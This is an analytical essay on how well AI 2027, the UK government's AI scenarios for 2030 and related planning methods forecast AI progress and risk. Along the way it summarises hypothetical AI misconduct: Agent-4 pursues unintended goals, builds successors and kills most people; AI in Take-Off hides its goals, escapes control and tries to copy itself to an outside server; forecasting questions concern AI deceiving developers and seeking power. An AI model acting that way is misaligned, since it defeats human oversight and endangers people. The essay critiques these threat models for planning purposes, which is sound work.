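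Meanwhile, China steals Agent-2 and stays only a few months behind. Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. After an employee leaks the warning signs to the press, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to keep racing or slow down.

In AI 2027, if OpenBrain keeps racing, Agent-4 designs successors that share its own goals. People hand over more and more decisions to these systems, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If OpenBrain slows down, it spends a few months switching to a safer design. This works, though very few people may end up holding power.

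The endings differ in luck as well as in the vote, so they are not simply two branches of a conditional forecast with the vote as its premise. Lifland says that the people in the slowdown ending have too little time to be confident in their new design, which happens to succeed. Readers would need the chance of catastrophe after each vote to tell how much a slowdown would reduce the danger, and the endings don't give it. The authors wrote the second ending partly to explore what success might involve, and partly so that readers would not think they were certain of disaster.

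### The most likely year and the median year

In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's website. It explained that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians had been somewhat later. A median is the date by which an event has an even chance of having happened. An invented forecast for AGI shows how the two can differ:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
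|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031–35 | 17% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

This forecaster's most likely year for AGI (the mode) is 2027, and the median is 2029. The forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that AGI will come after 2027 or never. The distribution is skewed because AGI could take decades longer than expected but can't arrive decades earlier.

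Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, while Lifland's was around 2031. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes. The scenario format encourages assumption drag because each month of the plot depends on the one before, which makes a scenario much slower to update than a number in a spreadsheet.

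In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, complained that several newspapers had confused the two measures by comparing its old mode with its new median. A reporter who did this with the forecaster in the table would report a two-year delay even though the forecast had not changed. The organisation conceded that it had not reported its old medians or new mode very prominently.

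### The case for one concrete story

Writing a detailed story forces people to notice gaps in their thinking. Lifland and his colleagues tried for some time to write a good ending in which making AI safe took more than two or three months, but they could not find one with believable international politics. Lifland considers this a useful discovery, though it is only weak evidence that no such path exists, since a handful of writers may have missed it. In 2026 the group published AI 2040, a scenario built around a much longer slowdown, but as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

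Details with dates attached can also be checked. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario in which he foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The team says he also got many things wrong, but readers can count his hits and misses, which they can't do with a warning that AI may soon change everything.

Stories also attract readers. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read *AI 2027*, including the US vice president, JD Vance. Lifland thinks newcomers to AI safety now arrive with a clearer idea of what might go wrong.

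The authors wanted AI 2027 to be one scenario among several and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternatives, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. More of them would have given readers something closer to the set of futures that Shell's managers received.

### What the detail costs

A story can be very unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. With twenty such steps, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

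The steps in *AI 2027* are not independent. Lifland points out that if full automation of coding comes early, it has probably taken less compute and research than many expected, so the later steps should also come quickly. If ten steps each have an 80 percent chance and nothing else is known, the chance that all ten happen could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent. But if each 80 percent already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance is about 11 percent, whether or not the steps are independent.

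Yet detail tends to make a story seem more likely, as it did for Tetlock's experts on Canada. A critic can also take the arithmetic too far, because the chance of losing control of AI is the sum over every path that leads there. It can be high even if this particular path is almost impossible. For example, a reader can doubt that Agent-2 would be stolen and still worry about automated AI research.

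A second scenario can also expose premises that are hard to see in a single one. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published an alternative by Steven Veld, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. In AI 2027, other companies are three to nine months behind. With a one-month lead, OpenBrain could hardly pause for several months without being overtaken, and one committee's vote would matter much less. By January 2026 the real race looked more like Veld's version.

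Lifland says the title helped fix readers' attention on 2027 more than the team had expected. Some readers were annoyed to learn that the year was not the authors' median. Their annoyance was understandable, since the authors had named the scenario after that year and said they were aiming for accuracy.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with actual events and concluded that quantitative progress was moving at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. For each measure, they estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. A measure that took eight months to make the progress the scenario allots to four, for example, had a pace of 50 percent.

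Some predictions were close. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Other predictions were too optimistic. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent.

The overall figure depends on how the forecasters combine the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so a simple average would give compute nearly half the weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore combined the results within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Their choice is reasonable, because they are much less sure what a given amount of compute can do than how much there will be, but it would be more convincing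 if they had published the weights with the scenario.

The choice also affects the date of the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the transition would start around December 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 84 percent, it would start around May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

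The team's grade for progress on METR's time horizons depended on which version of the forecast they used. Progress was at 104 percent of the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the original model that reaches superhuman coders in March 2027, but at 66 percent when compared with the graph the team had originally shared, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some were easy to get right. For example, the passage on how companies train a model's character was already true when the scenario came out. The clearest miss was the size of OpenBrain's lead, since Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months.

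In August 2026 the team graded the scenario again and estimated that the actual pace was roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. They had dropped some of the older predictions, so the rise from 65 percent is not a reliable measure of acceleration. They also found no sign that China had begun to merge its AI companies' research, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project had published no further grading by early October.

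The scenario faces a tougher test at the end of 2026. In a central run at the scenario's speed, AI by then succeeds 80% of the time on coding tasks that take a person about 120 hours, or three working weeks. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, at a success rate of only 50%. The tasks differ and companies may have better private models, but progress looks well behind the scenario's schedule.

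### Why the forecasts moved

The authors kept revising their forecasts after publication. The table shows their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
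| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

Outside critics soon found faults in the original model, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) presented in *Timelines Forecast*. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and a critic who writes as titotal. One fault concerned how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. The forecasters meant to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a total of 1.87 halfway. Their code instead interpolated the totals, which gives 3.06. This mistake alone made the median about nine months earlier.

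The replacement, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has three stages. In the first, forecasters estimate how METR's time horizons grow with effective compute and guess what horizon would be enough to automate all coding at an AI company. In the second, AI learns "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments. In the third, AI does all the research, and forecasters estimate how fast it can improve itself.

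The new model put the automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. By Lifland's estimates, about two years of the five-year delay came from a smaller speedup from AI before coding is fully automated. About one year each came from slower growth in compute and staff, from counting the compute that experiments need, and from revised estimates of other inputs. Only about 0.6 of the five years came from AI having progressed more slowly than the old inputs implied, so most of the delay was a correction to the forecasters' reasoning.

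The new model also weakened the case for an intelligence explosion, the story's most dramatic step. In the old version, once AI did all the research, each doubling of its effect on research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new version's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only better research taste drives the gains. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about 8 months at the old ratio and 22 at the new one. An explosion remains possible, because the doublings still get faster in 38 percent of the new model's simulations and growing compute can speed things up further.

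Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for automating coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of new measurements, Kokotajlo had shortened his estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, a difference of 15 months over ten doublings.

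He also lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, this moves his forecast about six months earlier still. The lower requirement is a judgement about what the measurement means, so an outsider would find it much harder to check than the shorter doubling time, which reflects a measured trend.

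In August the forecasts moved slightly earlier again. The team had added two ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that both gave results similar to the time-horizon method's, though he had chosen the inputs for all three himself.

### FutureSearch and the survey for 2025

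Of the contributors to the original forecast, FutureSearch's forecasters were the most cautious. Their overall median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2033, compared with Lifland's 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic's 2028. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* sets out their reasoning and adds that real software engineering requires setting priorities and communicating with teammates, even when humans choose the direction of research.

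The *AI 2027* team moved towards this position during 2025 and away from it in April 2026. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters also moved their date, from 2032 to 2031, after seeing "scarily close" parallels with the scenario. In the scenario, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic reported much the same of its Claude Mythos Preview, which it then withheld from general release.

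Other parallels are looser. In the story, the government's security rules push people sympathetic to AI safety out of OpenBrain. FutureSearch compares this with the US government's attempt to blacklist Anthropic as a supplier after the company refused some military terms. Both involve politics and AI safety, but they are different events. A story with hundreds of details will resemble some of the news, and FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many details were right.

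The survey of 421 forecasters that Epoch AI helped to analyse is easier to score. Respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue, but their median forecasts for difficult mathematics and machine-learning tests were almost exactly right. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was too high, at 88 percent against a result of 80.9 percent. Their forecast for a hacking test was too low, at 62 percent when the best model scored 82 percent. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

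People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores but disagree about whether high scores lead to automated research, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts is little evidence of whose long-range date is right. The same must apply to a year of grading *AI 2027*.

### Whether revision can replace conditions

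Frequent revision is a good defence against assumption drag. Kokotajlo and Lifland have published dated forecasts with reasons and revised them in both directions. New evidence can justify a change in either direction, so the reversal between January and April 2026 is not in itself a fault.

But readers can't tell whether a year and a half was the right revision after a few months of faster progress, because nobody had said beforehand how much such progress should change the forecast. In December Kokotajlo did list some evidence that would change his timelines. They would shorten if time horizons kept growing or if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and lengthen if revenue only doubled. Time horizons did keep growing quickly, and he shortened his timelines as he had said he would. He hadn't said, however, how much each result would change them, or that one impressive model might cut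 the required horizon by two thirds.

He also wrote in December that he had private information and expected his next update to shorten his timelines. A probability should already equal the average of its possible later values, weighted by their likelihood, so a forecaster who expects to revise in a known direction has not yet put everything he knows into the number.

Some of the December results were conditional forecasts. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, coding would become fully automated in 2034 if each doubling of the time horizon took as much progress as the last, instead of getting easier. If horizons also kept doubling about every four months, the date would be 2030. Anyone can produce more of these forecasts on the model's website. They are more useful to a planner than the latest median because they show which measurement to watch and how much it matters.

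The political premises remained unclear for longer. Lifland and Jurkovic said they assumed no government or voluntary slowdown, no catastrophe and no serious disruption to supplies, yet their overall forecasts were supposed to account for geopolitics and the economy. In August 2026 the team acknowledged that it had not been clear about this, and that some of its forecasters had assumed no slowdown while its documents implied that they had allowed for one. Its forecasts now apply only if AI develops as fast as technically feasible.

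That statement is clearer, but it covers only one branch. Ministers still need an estimate of how likely a slowdown is, and those considering one need to know when AGI would arrive if they went ahead with it. The August version of the model can simulate a cut in the compute available for AI development, so the team could also publish dates for the slowdown branch.

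## The UK government's AI scenarios of 2023 and 2026

*AI 2027* has one main storyline. The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and officials on scientific evidence, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, and three years later replaced them with five more for the same year. The office wrote the first set quickly in 2023 for an international summit on AI safety, and it appears in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The second set is in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Because the target year stayed the same and the method hardly changed, readers can see how well the first set held up over three years of AI progress.

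### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

More than 70 experts contributed to the office's 2023 work, which started with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each uncertainty, the office described two plausible extremes for 2030. For capability, the extremes were AI that only answers requests, under human oversight, and AI that sets its own goals and improves itself. Taking one extreme from each uncertainty gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations.

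To reduce the 32 possible futures, the office used morphological analysis, which removes combinations that do not make sense. Experts can compare the extremes of two uncertainties at a time instead of judging whole futures. The five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, so the experts have 40 judgements to make. If they decide that low capability is incompatible with high use, they remove 8 of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can combine in 2³ ways. If they also rule out open access with high cooperation, that excludes 8 futures too, but 2 of them have already been removed, so 18 remain.

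The office's actual judgements left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office scored each from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every uncertainty:

| 2023 scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers release powerful agents, which cause accidents and help attackers | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
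| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Big companies' narrow but reliable systems replace workers | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some from authoritarian states, lead to widespread misuse | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A company launches what looks like AGI, and nobody can test it fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

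Unlike the two-by-two grid, this method requires planners to judge which outcomes can occur together. But the 40 judgements are also premises, and if one is wrong, the planners may rule out the future that actually happens.

For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science kept the critical uncertainties with small changes. It separated the effect on jobs from the level of use, which made six uncertainties, and it moved shortages of compute and data from ownership to capability. Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but the office describes the narrowing process only for the first set. Four of the new scenarios are revisions of old ones, named here in brackets:

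| 2026 scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Open access | Security | Use | Jobs displaced | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | Progress slows and employers give AI little autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | Progress slows, open models nearly catch up and attackers outpace defenders | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth (new) | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
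| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | Equally capable AI replaces workers, and the profits go abroad | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife Edge) | AI surpasses experts, speeds up its own development and hides its goals | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In 2023 the most capable AI appeared in two scenarios, one with a safety score of 1 and the other with a score of 4. In 2026 the office merged them, so Take-Off, the only scenario with superhuman AI, is also the one in which AI escapes human control. If a policy fails in Take-Off, an official can't easily tell whether it failed because the AI was so capable or because it was misaligned.

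The 2023 and 2026 scores are not comparable because the office defined the extremes separately each year. In the 2023 scenario AI Disappoints, which scored 1 for capability, AI in 2030 still struggled with complex reasoning and high-quality video. In the 2026 set, a score of 1 means AI writes nearly all code and completes software tasks that would take an expert days.

### How the 2023 scenarios held up

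The office's 2026 report lists the changes since 2023. Chatbots had developed into agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and models had begun to reason before answering. Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. DeepSeek ended America's uncontested lead, and the US government shifted its priority from safety to growth. The table, which is not an official evaluation, compares these changes with the 2023 text.

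| What changed | Closest match in the 2023 set | Where the match falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and reasoning | Two scenarios have AI that plans, reasons and carries out long tasks alone | Both place it in the late 2020s |
| Investment boom | The office expected investment to keep rising in the short term | The scenario most concerned with investment has an "AI bust" in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | In one scenario, authoritarian states market cheap, capable AI from 2025; in another, open-source developers learn to use less compute | No scenario combines the two |
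| US turn from safety to growth | None of the five | The nearest is a "wildcard" in which rival states disregard safety |

The office correctly anticipated the kind of AI that was coming but expected it several years too late. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers build the first powerful agents by linking several narrow systems, and the big laboratories catch up a few weeks later. In fact, the big laboratories led. A department that relied on this scenario would have prepared for roughly the right technology but expected more time and watched the wrong developers.

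DeepSeek is the most impressive match. The Government Office for Science had written that a chip shortage in 2025 would push open-source developers towards systems that need less compute, and that AI services from authoritarian states would win some British users through "competitive pricing" and advanced capability. DeepSeek's R1 combined the two, as a cheap and capable open model from a Chinese company with restricted access to chips. The office had also told readers to expect a mixture of the scenarios, but five scenarios can be mixed in many ways, and it is much easier to choose the right mixture after the event.

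The office probably missed the American change of policy in its first set because it avoided imagining new government interventions, so that officials could test their own ideas. That is a reason to leave out British policy, but for an official in London, American policy is an outside condition, like the supply of chips, and belongs in the scenarios. The second set corrects this by including three scenarios in which the US government controls or steers the leading AI companies.

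The office reviewed the five critical uncertainties in 2026 and decided that they still captured the main questions. They did, but a question as broad as "how capable will AI become?" would remain a good one after almost any news. The extremes the office defined for each uncertainty are easier to test against events, and one pair fitted badly. The office had defined open access as more open-source development, lower spending and less compute per model, and controlled access as the reverse. A single scale from 1 to 5 between those extremes can't describe the situation in 2026, when open models were, by the office's own estimate, only about three months behind closed ones and the leading companies were spending more than ever on training.

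One of the experts' judgements about which outcomes go together also looks weaker. In 2023 they thought open-source developers would catch up if progress slowed, but the office acknowledged in 2026 that the gap had narrowed while progress was fast. This did little harm because the first set happened to include a scenario with both very capable AI and open access. The experts would have eliminated that scenario if they had treated the two as incompatible.

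The second set of scenarios may also underestimate the pace of change. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that AI's time horizon on software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling about every three months. Yet an annex to the same report gives a doubling time of about seven months, at which the time horizon would have reached only about 40 minutes. By METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, AI was already close to the level that the two slowest scenarios describe for 2030. The office warns that such tests do not measure messier kinds of work, where AI could still be progressing much more slowly.

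Officials will also find it hard to tell which of the 2026 scenarios is happening. In the two slow ones, progress slows only after 2028. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the decisive systems arrive from 2029. Until then AI advances quickly in every scenario, so fast progress in 2026 does little to show which one is under way. Readers of the 2023 set could soon check its 15 "turning points" for 2025, such as the AI bust, but the 2026 set has no equivalent list.

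### Leaving out likelihoods

The office did not estimate how likely each scenario is. It argues that AI involves deep uncertainty, which people can't resolve "by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". It also says that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future could move from one to another. Probabilities for the five scenarios would therefore be awkward to use, because they would not have to add up to 100 percent.

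These are reasonable grounds for not giving each scenario a probability, but officials still have to decide what to spend. Suppose that preparing the benefits system for mass unemployment costs £1 billion now and saves £6 billion in a future like Transformation Economy or Take-Off, but nothing in the others. The preparation is worth the money if the chance of such a future is more than one in six. An official who treats the five scenarios as equally likely will put that chance at 40 percent and approve the spending. But, as with the equally weighted climate scenarios, that figure depends on how many scenarios of each kind the office wrote.

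The office can't entirely avoid judging likelihood. In 2023 it treated superintelligence arising from self-improving AI as a wildcard, "possible, but not likely" by 2030. By 2026, one of its five main scenarios featured AI that accelerates its own development and outperforms experts at nearly all mental work. The office evidently now takes the possibility more seriously, but readers can't tell whether its estimate rose from 1 to 5 percent or from 5 to 40 percent.

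The office already sorts its scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply by 2030, and a workable compromise would be to give each of these outcomes a probability. Unlike the scenarios, the outcomes are mutually exclusive, and forecasters could revise the probabilities as evidence came in. Officials could then keep using the detailed scenarios without having to believe any one of them.

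### Leaving out British policy

Both sets of scenarios leave out any new policy by the UK government. If a scenario already included a new British regulator, an official could not use it to find out what difference a regulator would make. The office concedes in the first report that it is "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. Like climate projections that assume no new policy, the scenarios can serve as a baseline even though nobody expects the assumption to hold.

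In 2023 the office went further and excluded largely favourable futures, because most of the experts thought these would require government action. This made the set of scenarios gloomy. When the office had them tested in workshops with 32 members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, and they preferred AI Disappoints to the other four scenarios. The office accepts that its choice of scenarios probably influenced participants, though they had voiced more concern than excitement before seeing any of them.

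The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture, but it seems to have found it hard to describe a good future without including British policy. In this scenario AI is mostly secure because allies, including the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, have agreed on safety standards. The British government has therefore already acted, so an official deciding whether the UK should join such an agreement can't use Augmented Growth as a baseline without it.

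Restrictive policy by other countries is largely missing too. In every 2026 scenario, the office assumes that neither regulation nor a public backlash has stopped AI from spreading. Even at the highest level of cooperation it considers, countries share standards but still compete. No scenario includes an international agreement to slow AI down, so an official who wants to test a plan against one will have to write that scenario.

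### Use in government

According to the Government Office for Science, departments across government have used the scenarios to test policies, and the scenarios are "in regular demand". That shows officials found them interesting or convenient. To show that the scenarios improved a decision, the office would need to name a plan, the scenario in which it failed, and what the department changed as a result.

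The 2026 report describes one case in detail, that of the Department of Health and Social Care, which wanted to test its strategies and find actions that would work in several futures. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, and asked how the health system would deploy and govern it and whether Britain would build its own systems or buy them. It chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. Staff then examined the effects on patients, workers, the health and care systems, and equality. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, analysed the transcripts by theme, and used the results to refine the scenarios.

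This was careful work that went beyond the box-ticking researchers found at many Australian companies. But the account ends with better scenarios and does not mention any policy that the department dropped, delayed or redesigned.

The department also left out both scenarios in which progress slows, reasoning that the important question for health care is how to use advanced AI, not whether it will exist. This in effect gave slow progress a probability of zero in the exercise. A hospital plan that depends on AI doing most administrative work by 2030 could pass all three tests and still fail in Slow Burn. If the office had published even rough probabilities for the three rates of progress, the department would have had to explain this choice.

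### From possible worlds to government capabilities

In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, argued for scenario planning in AI governance because the future of AI was too uncertain for a strategy to rest on one forecast. It divided scenario planning into exploring possible scenarios and then evaluating strategies across them. It paid particular attention to futures in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years, because society would have little time to prepare.

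Emergency planners have good reason to concentrate on dangerous futures. But Tetlock's experiments suggest that people who imagine such futures come to think them more likely, so these scenarios need separate estimates of their probability. The Government Office for Science completed the exploration and gave departments instructions for the evaluation, which is much more work.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, criticise *AI Scenarios 2030* for exploring possible worlds rather than concentrating on what government must be able to do, though they see the exploration as perhaps a necessary first step. In Take-Off, for instance, a leaked memo suggests that an AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server. A capability-based planner would ask who in government would investigate the memo, and who has the legal power to make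 a cloud company shut the system down.

They also criticise the usual alternative, which is to rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst of them. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. The British risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away, so it misses much of what people fear from advanced AI.

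Capability-based planning comes from defence and homeland security. Here, a capability is something a government can do, rather than something AI can do. Mengesha and colleagues define it as a function applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. They listed 65 capabilities, then collected nearly 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They wanted to avoid the bias of an American list from the 2000s, in which 12 of the 15 disaster scenarios concerned terrorism.

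For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions. Would the capability help meet a need? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. A government then chooses a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, for example, a capability counts in every scenario where it is at least partly effective and does no severe harm. Governments can apply several rules to the same ratings, and they don't need to estimate how likely each scenario is.

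So far the researchers have run only a small pilot, in which they rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and they do not put much weight on the rankings. In most cases they judged that a government could not improvise the capability in time. The shortfall was greatest for loss of control and concentration of power, because existing institutions can already do part of what a biological or cyber emergency requires. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with only 11 of them might still fail.

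Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could start building these two capabilities before deciding how much risk to accept. But four of the five rules count capabilities that are only partly effective, so some agreement among those rules is to be expected. The fifth counts only capabilities that change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off deployed systems came first with 32 percent. Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario but would rarely stop a crisis on its own.

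The researchers also checked their scenarios against the office's five futures and found that each could occur in at least two of them. They conclude that the government can't dismiss the resulting needs as outside its own view of the future. That is true, but most of the scenarios fit Take-Off much better than Slow Burn, so how much a minister should spend preparing for them still depends on how likely Take-Off is. Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove the problem because, as the researchers acknowledge, choosing which scenarios to include also gives some futures more weight than others.

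Rating all 65 capabilities would take thousands of expert judgements. The method also doesn't show when a government should pay for a capability it may need later, or what any of the capabilities would cost. The Cabinet Office already leads a regular assessment of 23 national capabilities for responding to emergencies, and it could use the results there. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody in government has the job of working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

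## Conditional trees: asking what would change a forecast of AI risk

The Government Office for Science gave officials five scenarios but few early signs for telling them apart. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Philip Tetlock works, started with one question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and asked people which earlier events would most change their answer. They arranged these events in a conditional tree. Each event splits the future into a branch where it happens and a branch where it doesn't, and each branch has its own probability of extinction.

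### From interviews to questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which FRI ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They defined AI-caused extinction as the world population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.

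In an interview of about an hour, the expert first estimated the probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. The expert listed several, chose the most informative one and re-estimated the probability of extinction supposing it happened. They repeated this for two later dates, tracing a path of increasingly strong warnings. To use invented numbers, an expert at 10 percent might move to 20 percent if an AI system deceived its developers by 2030, and to 40 percent if developers also had to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050.

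FRI's staff turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions precise enough for a judge to settle. One of them, "administrative disempowerment", is whether AI systems in some country will do any of several things by 2030, such as preventing 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. FRI used these answers, along with guesses from colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question on this list, and 11 experts answered three or six questions each. Initially, the experts put the risk of extinction at 16.8 percent on average and the superforecasters at 0.25 percent.

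### The value of information

FRI ranked the questions by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from the answer. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10 percent. An indicator has a 20 percent chance of occurring. The forecaster's estimate will rise to 30 percent if it occurs and fall to 5 percent if it doesn't. These figures fit together, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. The average shift is:

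0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points

If an event would raise the estimate to 90 percent but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, finding out whether it happens would shift the estimate by about 0.16 points on average. A forecaster who watched for it would probably learn almost nothing.

FRI's measure works the same way, except that it uses logarithms to measure how far the forecast moves. A tenfold rise in a tiny risk then counts for more than it would in percentage points. For a move from an old probability p to a new probability q, the distance is:

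D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

If A is the catastrophe and C the indicator, then:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(A|C), P(A)) + P(not C) × D(P(A|not C), P(A))

With natural logarithms, the example gives 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044. FRI divides this by the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the most the forecaster could learn. For someone at 10 percent, that maximum is 0.325, so the question provides about 14 percent of it. In percentage points, certain knowledge would shift the forecast by an average of 18 points and the indicator by 8, which is 44 percent as much. FRI's scores therefore look low even for quite useful questions.

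The measure covers only changes in belief, so a question can score well even if its answer would come too late for anyone to act on it.

### What the two groups wanted to know

The table shows some of the questions that scored highest with one group or the other, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and a panel finds that the response has not reduced the risk | 6.3 | Not asked |
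| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system by 2050 because it sought power | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| By 2070, spending on compute is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5 | 10.2 |
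| No AI system by 2070 is both generally capable and aligned | 0.4 | 14.7 |

The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts cared more about alignment. The last event raised the experts' estimates by half on average but slightly lowered the superforecasters', perhaps because a world without aligned AGI in 2070 may have no AGI at all.

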